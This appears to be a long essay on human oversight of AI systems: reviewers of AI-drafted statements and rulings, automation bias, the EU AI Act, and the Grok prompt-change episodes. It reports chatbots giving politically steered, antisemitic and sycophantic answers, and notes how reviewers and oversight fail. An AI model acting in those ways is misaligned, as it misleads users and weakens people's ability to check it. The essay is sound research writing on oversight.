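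This distinction is independent of the one between item review and system review. The complaints officer and the auditor both act after publication, but the officer reviews one statement while the auditor looks for patterns across hundreds.

Timing affects which skills an overseer needs and which pressures she faces. The facilitator has to understand the residents' arguments and usually has to work quickly. The auditor needs to know enough statistics to see that some kinds of opinion are left out more often than others. An outside auditor may also be lenient with a client in the hope of being hired again. Laux suggests rotating auditors for this reason, though he accepts that rotation means they have less experience with the system.

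Developers' role in oversight is harder to define. The people who trained the reward model influenced every statement before the facilitator saw it, so they may have more effect on the outcome than she does. Laux would give developers oversight duties case by case, where the people using a system could not otherwise oversee it. Gaube and colleagues want the layers of oversight to be connected, so that someone who checks outputs can pass a problem to people who can retrain or redesign the system. Without that connection, a facilitator who keeps finding the same omission can only correct it each time.

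### Meaningful human control

A separate line of thought, which began with autonomous weapons, concerns whether a system of people and machines is under "meaningful human control". *Meaningful human control* (2021) sets out two conditions from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its behaviour and possible effects.

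The council could test tracking directly. It could delete the worry about parental influence from the two opponents' texts, run the system several times with and without it, and compare the drafts. If the drafts came out the same, the system was not responding to that reason.

Tracing is harder to establish. The facilitator may understand what it means to misrepresent a resident but not why the system does it, while an engineer may understand the mechanism but never think about the resident. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) bases tracing on whether the person directing a system understood what it produced and endorses it. By that standard, a facilitator's signature on a statement they could not properly check does little to establish tracing.

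As *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) points out, the theory is meant for systems with many people behind them, and only some of those people have to meet the conditions. This is sensible, since nobody expects every council employee to understand a language model. But it also means that one knowledgeable engineer at the supplier could satisfy the tracing condition while the facilitator approves statements blindly.

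Tracking can also succeed at one level and fail at another. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes proximal reasons, such as the facilitator's instruction to make a statement shorter and friendlier, from distal ones, such as the council's wider aim of learning where residents disagree. A system that cut the disagreement out of the statement could fully follow the instruction but defeat the council's aim.

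### From reviewing outputs to being in control

An institution that has a person approve an AI system's work usually relies on something like this argument:

1. A person reviews each output before it takes effect.
2. That person can recognise a bad output.
3. That person has the time and authority to change or stop it.
4. That person will do so when necessary.
5. Therefore, people are in control of the system.

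The first premise is the easiest to satisfy because an institution only has to give somebody the job. The others depend on details of the work that a written policy may not mention. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) lists twelve common assumptions about oversight that it considers flawed. The table sorts them by the step of the argument they support.

| Step | Assumptions that the EDPS disputes |
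|---|---|
| A person reviews the output | Automation leaves human judgement unaffected. A decision is not automated if a person supervises it. |
| The person can recognise a bad output | The system will meet only the conditions its designers expected. It will hand unusual cases to a person. Explanations improve oversight. Operators know what to do. |
| The person has time and authority | Operators have real authority. They have working tools to override the system. They are in a fit state to step in. |
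| The person will act | Operators have fitting intentions. |
| People are in control | People and machines work better together. Oversight makes up for a system's defects. |

These assumptions have failed in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to override it, but the third assumption often did not hold. According to the EDPS, advisers had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to disagree, and some local managers discouraged or banned overrides.

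In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, a system compared tax and welfare records and produced debt notices. Staff were supposed to review the notices and could in theory override them. But their targets rewarded issuing more notices, and many staff processed them without a proper check. The fourth premise failed there, and better training in how the system worked would probably not have helped.

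In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more basic difficulty with the second premise. Organisations automate a task because a machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the same operator to check that the machine is doing it well.

Even if all four premises were true, they would support only the narrower conclusion that a person can stop certain bad outputs. A facilitator who caught every bad statement would still have no say over the question the council asked, the voting rule or what the council did with the results.

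### Green's objection

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 required human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement but did not properly define "meaningful".

Green objects that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask, and that the policies lend legitimacy to faulty systems. The next section covers the experiments behind the first objection.

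Green's main example of the second is a 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court had doubts about the tool's accuracy and fairness, but it let judges use the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the defendant's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that the court's doubts still stand if it is.

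A human check can also shift blame from leaders to the staff who do the checking. Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigators. But the chief had himself said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

The public may also be reassured too easily. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI system to plan treatment, but only one has doctors review the plans. Research suggests that people are more comfortable when a human is involved, whether or not the human improves anything. The words "approved by a facilitator" under a group statement might discourage residents from asking what the statement left out.

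Sterz and colleagues describe this evidence as mixed and think it would be a mistake to give up on human oversight because of it. In some studies, operators did catch a system's errors. Green himself cites child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

The kind of task matters too. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, and a judge cannot check whether a defendant will be arrested next year. A facilitator, by contrast, can check a draft against five short opinions, though not against a thousand.

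Green's second complaint, which is harder to answer, is that even a perfect reviewer cannot justify using a system for an unsuitable purpose, and may make the purpose harder to criticise. If the council replaced a referendum with AI-written statements, residents would still be unable to vote, however carefully a reviewer edited the statements.

### Designs that do not rely on one reviewer

Green would keep people in the process, but he proposes that a public agency first justify in writing why an algorithm suits a particular decision, with evidence that the people assigned to oversee it can do so. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Under a similar rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments must publish a report and get the city council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

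The town council could do the same with its group statements. Before adopting the system, it could give several facilitators a batch of drafts, some with an objection deliberately removed, and publish how many of the omissions the facilitators found. Laux similarly points out that an organisation can give an overseer two pages of instructions and tick a box on a checklist, but it has to test the overseer afterwards to find out whether the instructions work. He admits that such testing is slow and expensive.

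Once a system is running, the council could ask two people to check each statement. The EDPS calls this the "four-eyes principle" and describes two versions. In one, the second person reviews the first person's decision. In the other, both decide without seeing each other's answers. Separate decisions seem better for finding omissions, because a facilitator who knows that a colleague has approved a draft may check it less carefully.

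If two facilitators each miss 30 per cent of omissions and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 9 per cent. But if they tend to miss the same omissions, perhaps because both read the fluent draft before the opinions, together they could still miss close to 30 per cent. The council should therefore measure what a second reviewer adds before paying for one.

Planted errors could help keep reviewers alert. Airport security software inserts images of fictional threats into X-ray scans at unpredictable times and shows screeners whether they spotted them. The council could slip in drafts with known omissions in the same way. If there were too many statements to read, the council could review only a sample, but residents whose statements fell outside the sample would have no protection, and any correction would come after publication.

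Laux's broader idea is "institutionalised distrust". Democracies earn trust partly by assuming that officials may fail or abuse their power, which is why they have elections, courts and limited terms of office. He recommends similar precautions for AI oversight, including limited terms for overseers, decisions by more than one person and a right to go to court. A council that adopted AI to save money would have to spend some of the savings on these precautions.

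None of these designs settles what counts as an error. Two careful facilitators might disagree about whether dropping a reason that only one resident gave is an omission or reasonable editing. The council would have to choose a standard before testing anyone, and residents should be able to see it.

### A hundred accurate notes

Good reviewers can approve every item and still let through a bad overall result. Suppose an AI system writes a hundred notes correcting posts on a social network, and all the posts come from the same political side. Every note is accurate and well sourced, so a conscientious person reviewing them one at a time could approve them all.

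That side may have written most of the misleading posts, so this result does not prove bias. If each side had written half of them and the system had chosen among them at random, the chance that all hundred notes would be on one side's posts would be practically zero. If that side had written 90 per cent, the chance would be about 1 in 38,000. If it had written 99 per cent, the chance would rise to 37 per cent. These figures assume that the notes are independent, which they would not be if many dealt with the same widely shared rumour.

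An overseer therefore needs to know about the misleading posts that received no note, but someone reviewing a single note never sees them. The reviewer in this example has causal power, self-control and good intentions, and she knows enough to catch a false note but not a slanted selection of notes. Because she can oversee accuracy effectively but not balance, Sterz and colleagues' definition works here only if one specifies which risk the oversight is supposed to reduce.

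The overseer's power to reject notes also can't fix the imbalance. She could reject accurate notes until the numbers looked more even, but readers would lose true corrections. Fixing the imbalance means finding the posts the system missed, which requires someone who can change how it searches.

This kind of audit could turn into a demand for equal numbers of notes on each side's posts, which would mislead readers if one side really did post more falsehoods. An auditor should instead compare how often similarly misleading posts from each side receive a note. People will disagree about which posts are misleading, so the auditor would need judges from both sides and should publish the cases on which they differed.

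### An owner who changes the answers

The slant in the notes may have been unintentional. But sometimes the person with the most control over a system changes its political answers on purpose. Events in 2025 involving Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, show how different the two situations look to an overseer.

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives before it answers. The change directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers.

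In July, xAI itself added an instruction telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. It removed the line after Grok posted antisemitic messages. The company blamed the messages on outdated code that had led Grok to echo users' extremist posts.

That same month, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. By the next day, Grok's answer had changed to low fertility rates, according to The New York Times's *How Elon Musk Is Remaking Grok in His Image* (2025). The newspaper tested different versions of the published instructions and found that the July changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of a set of political questions and to the left on some others.

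xAI's remedies suit the problem it described in May. A review requirement can stop an employee who acts alone. It does much less to restrain an owner, who can approve the change or appoint the reviewers. Publishing the prompts was more useful to outsiders, because it let journalists compare versions. But it gave them knowledge without any power over the result, and a prompt does not reveal everything that a company has changed in a model's training.

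Musk met the first three of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. He had the power to change the answer, knew which answer he objected to and followed through. Whether his intentions were fitting depends on his role. He might say he was correcting a biased answer, and critics would say he was replacing it with his own opinion. Sterz and colleagues expect an overseer to consider users and other affected people, but an owner is badly placed to judge whether he has done so.

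The idea of meaningful human control has the same difficulty. Grok tracked its owner's reasons closely, and people at xAI presumably understood how. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* reports an argument that this is not enough, because a system must respond to good reasons and not merely to whatever moves the person in charge. This requirement would rule out acting on an owner's whim, but it would not settle which reasons are good on a political question where citizens disagree.

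A chatbot can therefore be under firm human control while the public has almost no control over it. Newspaper owners also set political lines, and few people think the public should be able to overrule them, but a chatbot's users may not know that its answers have changed. A modest form of public control would require whoever controls the chatbot to announce significant changes and let independent testers compare the old and new versions. The testers could publish their findings but would have no authority to dictate the answers.

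### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, makes effective human oversight a legal duty, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the developer, has to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable overseers to:

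- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

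Sterz and colleagues find most of their conditions in these rules. The items on understanding and interpretation concern epistemic access, and those on overriding and stopping concern causal power and self-control. The rules contain little that corresponds directly to fitting intentions. They also note that the list in Article 14 mentions a system's output but not its input. This gap is important for the facilitator, who cannot tell whether a statement is fair without reading the opinions it is based on.

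Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems. It also does not expressly require an organisation to test whether its overseers catch errors. In-Mind calls the Act's approach "at best, empirically naïve" for reasons like these.

Two of the high-risk uses listed in point 8 of Annex III come close to AI mediation. The first covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts, or to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution (settling disputes outside court). Recital 61 limits the out-of-court use to proceedings whose outcomes have legal effects for the parties. The second covers systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes tools whose output voters do not see directly, such as software for organising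 a campaign.

The table gives a likely reading of how these entries apply to systems used in the EU. Courts have not settled most of these points.

| Use | High-risk under point 8? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a binding arbitration award | Probably | The system applies law to facts, and the award binds the parties |
| Suggesting a compromise that parties may refuse | Unclear | The suggestion has no legal effect, but a signed settlement does |
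| Drafting a residents' statement for a council | Probably not | It decides no dispute and is not meant to influence a vote |
| Writing notes on social media posts | Probably not | The usual purpose is to correct posts |
| Answering general political questions | Probably not | The provider does not offer the chatbot as a tool for influencing votes |
| Persuading people how to vote | Yes | This is the use that the entry describes |

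Much depends on the word "intended". The Act defines a system's intended purpose largely by what its provider says in instructions, sales material and technical documents. A chatbot that shifts many users' political opinions could therefore fall outside Annex III if its provider markets it as a general assistant. (The Act's separate transparency rules, in Article 50, may still apply.)

Listed systems are also exempt if they pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. A provider might argue that this exception covers a tool that only sorts an arbitrator's documents by date. The argument would be much weaker for a system that drafts the reasoning and proposes who should win.

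An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed these oversight duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). When the delay was still a proposal, Laux attributed it to a lack of technical standards on how to carry out oversight in practice. Until December 2027, Article 14 will not require arbitration bodies in the EU to have a person review AI-drafted awards.

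## Why people defer to automated judgements

Green's first objection to human oversight is that people mostly cannot do the checking that policies require. One reason is deference, or accepting a judgement because of its source without assessing the reasons for it. A facilitator defers if she approves an AI-drafted statement on the voting age because the system is usually right, without comparing it with the five opinions it is based on.

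Deferring to an automated aid often does no harm. It is called automation bias when it leads people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or miss something the aid failed to flag (an error of omission). Suppose the council's system also highlights contentious passages in residents' texts. The facilitator makes an error of commission if she approves a draft stating that all five residents support the change when two oppose it. She makes an error of omission if she skims a paragraph about parental influence because the system did not highlight it.

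### Anchoring and algorithm aversion

A person can lean towards an AI system's answer without deferring to it. One way this happens is anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. An anchored person still thinks about the question, but starts from the system's answer and doesn't move far enough away from it.

Researchers can measure the pull of advice by comparing a person's judgement before and after receiving it. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a widely used formula:

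weight of advice = (final judgement − first judgement) ÷ (advice − first judgement)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20 per cent of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. An AI system then gives an estimate of 40 per cent, and she revises hers to 30. Her weight of advice is (30 − 20) ÷ (40 − 20), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had ignored the system and 1 if she had adopted its answer.

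Moving halfway towards advice can be rational, because two independent estimates are usually better than one. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that people should give well-meant, independent advice a weight of about 0.5, though they typically give it only about 0.3. This becomes a problem when people cannot tell good advice from bad and move towards both.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, in which people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy. The public followed wrong advice from an AI system in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice. An institution that guards only against deference could therefore make its reviewers'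 decisions worse by teaching them to distrust a system that is usually right.

### When deference is reasonable

Nobody can check everything, so an arbitrator in a construction dispute accepts a laboratory's report on concrete strength without repeating the tests. Few people would call that a bias, because the laboratory has a record on this kind of test, the losing side can have a sample tested elsewhere, and the laboratory gains nothing from either result. An AI mediator would deserve similar trust if its reliability were known, its judgements could be independently checked, and it had no hidden stake in the outcome.

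People need to know how reliable a system is at the task in question. A system that adds up invoices almost perfectly may be much worse at deciding whose delay caused a loss. Yet people often rely on systems whose record they have never seen. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports that officials in Catalonia disagreed only 3.2 per cent of the time with RisCanvi, a system they use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Only 18 per cent of the prisoners it classed as high-risk reoffended, and the officials probably did not know this. A high-risk label can still be useful even if most of the people it covers never reoffend, but an official needs the figure to decide how much weight to give the label.

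A check is independent only if it could realistically give a different answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on looking things up with chatbots, some participants checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot.

Commercial chatbots often fail the third condition, given their developers' incentive to make them sycophantic.

Even the first condition is hard to meet for a group statement. Until the council has defined what counts as an unfair omission and measured how often the system makes one, the facilitator's belief that the system is "usually right" is only an impression, and she has little reason to defer to the system.

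A participant in an experiment who follows wrong advice from a system that is right 95 per cent of the time may have behaved sensibly and been unlucky. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers have to show that participants would have done better by using the evidence available to them.

### Seeing the advice first

Agudo and colleagues' own experiments meet that standard. In the first, 150 people from Spain judged three criminal cases. The seven witness statements in each case all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low, and was right about the first two cases and wrong about the third. Roughly half the participants saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgement. The others judged first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it.

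On the third case, 66 per cent of the people who had not yet seen the wrong rating judged correctly, compared with 37 per cent of those who had. But the first group lost most of this advantage when they saw the rating. Only 43 per cent of them then answered correctly, against 34 per cent of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 participants endorsed the system's wrong rating. Another 58 gave the correct answer, so the remaining 67 must have chosen "medium", the only other option. Wrong advice seems mostly to have made people unsure of something they could have worked out. A similarly unsure facilitator might keep a resident's objection in the statement but tone it down.

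A second experiment, with 260 people, nine cases and a scale from 0 to 100, gave similar results. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, the average estimate of the probability of guilt was 28 among people who had already seen a wrong rating and 18 among those who had not. Again, judging before seeing the rating gave no lasting protection, and about 30 per cent of each group handled all three wrong ratings correctly. Correct ratings improved accuracy in the first experiment but made no significant difference in the second, so wrong ratings did harm more consistently than correct ones helped.

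Reading several short texts and forming an overall view is close to what a facilitator does, but the participants were not professionals and the system gave them a verdict without reasons. A drafted statement or award includes fluent reasons, which could make it more persuasive or give a careful reader more to check.

A verdict alone can sway people. In *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 977 students, graduates and professionals decided which research abstracts belonged in a literature review. Some saw an AI system recommend abstracts, some saw it disapprove of them and others saw no AI verdict. The abstracts also carried the name of a prestigious journal, a less prestigious one or none. The AI verdicts consistently biased people's decisions. Journal prestige had little influence, and mainly led people to include irrelevant abstracts. The task resembles deciding which residents'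 reasons to include in a group statement, where a system's verdict that a reason is minor could similarly bias the decision.

### Expert pathologists

Expertise might be expected to protect people from deferring to automated judgements. Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, at least two weeks later, with a working AI system. The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25 per cent, the level a common genetic test requires.

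In 67 of the 560 assisted judgements, an expert moved their estimate across the 25 per cent line to agree with the system. The change corrected a mistake 29 times and made a correct judgement wrong 38 times. Yet the experts' typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7, or from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had only ten seconds per image.

These results are compatible because the experts gave the system's estimate almost as much weight as their own. Averaging brings most estimates closer to the truth, but it can also push a close case across a decision threshold. The pathologist's estimate moved only from 20 to 30 per cent, but that reversed her decision. Similarly, a small change in an arbitrator's view of how strong a claim is can decide who wins.

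Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7 per cent, counting the 38 of 560 judgements that experts changed from right to wrong after the system gave wrong advice. The true rate could be higher, because the system was right on many of the 560 and could not have misled anyone on those. It could also be lower, because no group repeated the task unaided, and some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks anyway.

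Time pressure made these mistakes larger, with an average error of 28 points instead of 19, but not more frequent. Experts with more experience relied on the system less. Reading tissue samples is very different from reading an argument, so the study is better evidence that experts are susceptible to such mistakes than of how often an arbitrator or editor would make them.

### Reviewers who correct too little or too much

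In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to an overseer's daily work. They asked 2,784 online workers to check ten figures on companies' greenhouse gas emissions, supposedly from an AI system, against tables from the companies' reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors. They call accepting a wrong figure undercorrection and rejecting a right one overcorrection.

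Workers in the experiment caught 82 per cent of the errors in which digits were wrong and about 77 per cent of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those they could recognise only by understanding the rules for counting emissions. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so the low figure may reflect the difficulty of the task more than deference. In mediation, misquoting a resident is like getting a digit wrong, while playing down an objection is more like breaking the counting rules, because a reviewer needs a clear idea of what a fair summary is to notice it.

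The researchers also made disagreeing harder for half the workers, who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one. These workers rejected fewer figures. They missed more errors but also spoiled fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy barely changed. RisCanvi similarly makes disagreeing harder than agreeing. An official who wants to change its rating needs a second person to approve the change, while agreeing takes one click. This could account for some of the 97 per cent agreement.

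Whether a review is worth having depends on both undercorrection and overcorrection. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong. A reviewer fixes half of the wrong drafts, leaving 50, but introduces errors into 2 per cent of the 900 correct ones, which adds 18. After the review, 68 drafts are wrong. If she had fixed only a tenth of the wrong drafts, 90 would have remained and the total would have been 108, more than the 100 there would have been without a review.

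More generally, suppose that a share *e* of drafts are wrong, and that the reviewer corrects a share *c* of those and makes a share *s* of the sound drafts wrong. The share wrong after review is then *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*, so review reduces the share of wrong drafts only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. The table gives examples for 1,000 drafts.

| Wrong before review | Share of wrong drafts corrected | Share of sound drafts spoiled | Wrong after review |
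|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 2% | 68 |
| 100 | 31% | 2% | 87 |
| 100 | 18% | 2% | 100 |
| 100 | 10% | 2% | 108 |
| 20 | 50% | 2% | about 30 |

In the last row, the system has improved but the reviewer's performance has not changed. With only 20 wrong drafts, she would have to correct 98 per cent of them to make up for the sound ones she spoils. A review that was useful when the council bought the system can therefore become harmful after an upgrade.

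The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are. A reviewer who catches one draft that reverses a group's position, but makes another draft slightly clumsy, has done more good than harm. But few institutions count the drafts that reviewers make worse, so most wouldn't know whether their reviewers help overall.

### Judges who often overrule the advice

Real judges seem to defer much less than these experiments suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on tools that predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. They conclude that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions, and find no sign of over-reliance.

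The best evidence is a randomised trial of 1,891 cases, in which judges made some decisions with a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a simple scoring tool, and others without one. Judges followed the recommendations 70 per cent of the time, but they made about as many wrong decisions of each kind with the tool as without it, so they may mostly have followed the advice when they already agreed with it. A study of sentencing in Virginia found that another tool's influence declined over time.

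But frequent disagreement does not show that judges were overseeing the tools well. In Virginia, departures from the recommendations were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants. Another study, of 62 judges, found that some outperformed the algorithm, apparently by using details it lacked, such as aggravating circumstances, well. The weaker judges jailed people for having an out-of-state address, which predicted little.

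Several things could explain why judges resist advice that laypeople follow. A judge hears from both sides, has information that the tool lacks, and decides partly on grounds, such as deterrence, that no risk score covers. The judge also receives a score and still has to reach a decision. An arbitrator who receives a draft award starts with a decision already written, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's reassuring findings may not extend to AI-drafted rulings. They acknowledge that their review was not exhaustive, and it mostly covers American courts using fairly simple tools.

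### Members of the public

Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has less training than a judge and less evidence than a facilitator. This may lead to what Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, researchers at the Wharton School, call "cognitive surrender." In an article by Wharton Executive Education (2026), Nave distinguishes this from ordinary delegation. A person using a calculator hands over one sum but stays in charge of the reasoning. In cognitive surrender, the AI system makes the decision, and the person adopts it as their own without noticing.

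Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, add AI to the model in which people have a fast, intuitive system of thought and a slow, deliberate one. Their participants accepted wrong AI answers 80 per cent of the time and were more confident than people working without AI. Participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it when it was wrong.

A second study removes one possible excuse for this behaviour. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used a model that was usually wrong on the questions in the experiment, so that nobody could explain the results as sensible delegation to a reliable tool. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* gives the main figures:

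| Condition | Correct answers | Admitted not knowing |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 27% | 44% |
| AI advice | 9% | 3% |
| AI advice and pay for accuracy | 16% | 8% |

The AI advice led many people who would have admitted they didn't know to give a wrong answer instead. That is a serious problem for information mediation, where "I don't know" is often the best response to a disputed claim. Participants may have expected the model to be as good as the chatbots they normally use, which would make their trust more understandable but would also show how little they noticed about the answers they were given.

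Chatbot fact-checks generally help people. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), 705 Americans discussed news headlines with live chatbots. They came to trust false headlines less and true ones more, mostly regardless of whether the chatbot shared their politics. But they also changed their judgements when the chatbot's check was wrong or inconclusive. The experiment closely resembles real information mediation, and it suggests that a fact-checking chatbot's value depends almost entirely on its accuracy, because users will not filter out its mistakes.

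Giving people ways to check an AI's answers does not solve the problem of over-reliance. In *The Decision to Verify*, 87 per cent of participants used at least one fact-checking tool at some point, yet over-reliance persisted. Participants agreed more often with a chatbot that had a warm tone, specifically when it was wrong. A smaller study, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), observed people as they answered questions with ChatGPT. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of those the person's final answer repeated the error.

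Most of these questions had a correct answer. There is often no correct advice to give about a quarrel, which makes deference harder to measure and probably harder for the person to notice. The sycophancy experiments showed that people move towards the chatbot's judgement of who was in the right, but could not show whether they had weighed the reasons it gave or just accepted its support.

In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw argues, as a point about method, that showing people an AI answer is different from letting them decide whether to consult a live system. A member of the public can decide whether to consult a chatbot, but a facilitator or arbitrator whose software opens with a finished draft cannot choose to think without it unless someone designs the process to allow that.

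### What reduces deference

Asking people to judge before they see the system's advice is the best-supported way to reduce over-reliance, though the effect is limited. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research in which this worked. Agudo and colleagues found that people often abandon a correct judgement once they see a wrong one from the system, so judging first may not be enough. They suggest that a person decide first, use the AI system for a second opinion, and refer disagreements to a third party. Order does not always matter so much. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

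For group statements, the facilitator could list the reasons in the five opinions before opening the draft, then tick off each one she finds there. Her list would stay in the record, so a colleague could see if she had dropped a reason after reading the draft. This would take a few minutes for five short texts. The list would also help her catch errors of omission, which most of the experiments above did not test. Those experiments gave people a wrong answer to reject, but a facilitator has nothing to react to when a draft leaves out an objection.

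Explanations have a weaker record. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. The pathologists who made 38 good judgements worse also had explanations on screen. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when they make checking the answer much easier than working it out alone.

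This suggests that the system would help the facilitator more by marking the parts of each resident's text that the draft statement had not used than by linking each sentence of the draft to the opinion it came from. Links would let the facilitator quickly spot an invented claim, but they would not reveal a missing objection, because the draft would have no sentence to link to it.

Showing people the case for both answers may also help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), when the AI system's own guess was wrong, participants who saw AI-written arguments for both possible answers were more accurate than those who did not. This result was exploratory, and people working with the system were no more accurate overall than the system alone.

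Telling reviewers how often a system is wrong seems an obvious remedy. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, tested this with AI models as the reviewers, so the experiment provides little evidence about people. A model checked financial briefs drafted by another AI system. When Lijo told it that 3 per cent of drafts contained an error and the true rate was 30 per cent, it missed a wrong figure in 22.5 per cent of briefs. It missed none when he gave it the true rate. Telling the model to treat the stated rate as unverified made little difference, which is a concern for anyone who plans to have one AI system check another.

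Lijo's mathematical model does apply to human reviewers, at least in theory. It treats checking as a search with diminishing returns. If finding an error takes κ minutes on average, the chance of still not having found it after *V* minutes is e^(−*V*/κ). A reviewer who wants to minimise the total time lost, including the time that missed errors cost later, should check for

*V* = κ × ln(*q* ÷ *q*†) minutes,

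where *q* is the error rate she expects and *q*† is the rate below which checking costs more than it saves. In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes, fixing it takes ten and missing it costs ten hours, which makes *q*† about 0.85 per cent. If 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the reviewer knows this, she should spend about 12 minutes on each, and eight or nine errors will get through. If she believes that only ten are wrong, she will spend less than a minute on each, and about 85 will get through. Nobody has tested these figures on people, who may not check in such an orderly way, but they show how an overstated accuracy claim could undermine a conscientious reviewer.

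The evidence better supports using seeded errors to measure deference than to reduce it. Beck and colleagues gave some workers three wrong suggestions at the start and others three correct ones, and this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the next seven. The workers apparently received no feedback on the early errors, whereas airport screeners find out whether they spotted the fake threat. The results also depend on which kinds of error an institution plants. If the council planted only misquotations, its facilitators might catch four fifths of them and still miss most of the softened objections.

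Paying people to be accurate has had limited effect. Beck and colleagues offered workers a bonus for accuracy, but it did not make them more accurate, perhaps because it was small and only the top tenth could win it. In the "I don't know" study, paying for accuracy recovered less than half of what people had lost by consulting the AI system. Holding people answerable for how they reached a decision might work better, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accountability among the factors that appear to affect automation bias. Many oversight policies depend on accountability, but this is thin evidence for it.

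The evidence on training is indirect. The West Point cadets accepted wrong advice less often than the public, but the academy also selects its students, so training may not explain the difference. The cadets were also still reluctant to accept correct advice. Attitudes may matter as much as training. In Beck and colleagues' study, workers who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct figures. A council could sensibly include some sceptics among its reviewers, particularly if volunteers for AI work tend to be enthusiasts.

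Anyone who tries these measures needs to count the sound drafts that reviewers spoil as well as the errors they catch. Suppose a training course taught the reviewer of the 1,000 drafts to be more suspicious. She now corrects 60 per cent of the wrong drafts instead of half, but spoils 4 per cent of the sound ones instead of 2. The council would see ten more corrections and might call the course a success, even though the number of wrong drafts left after review had risen from 68 to 76.

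## Who decides a dispute when AI drafts the ruling

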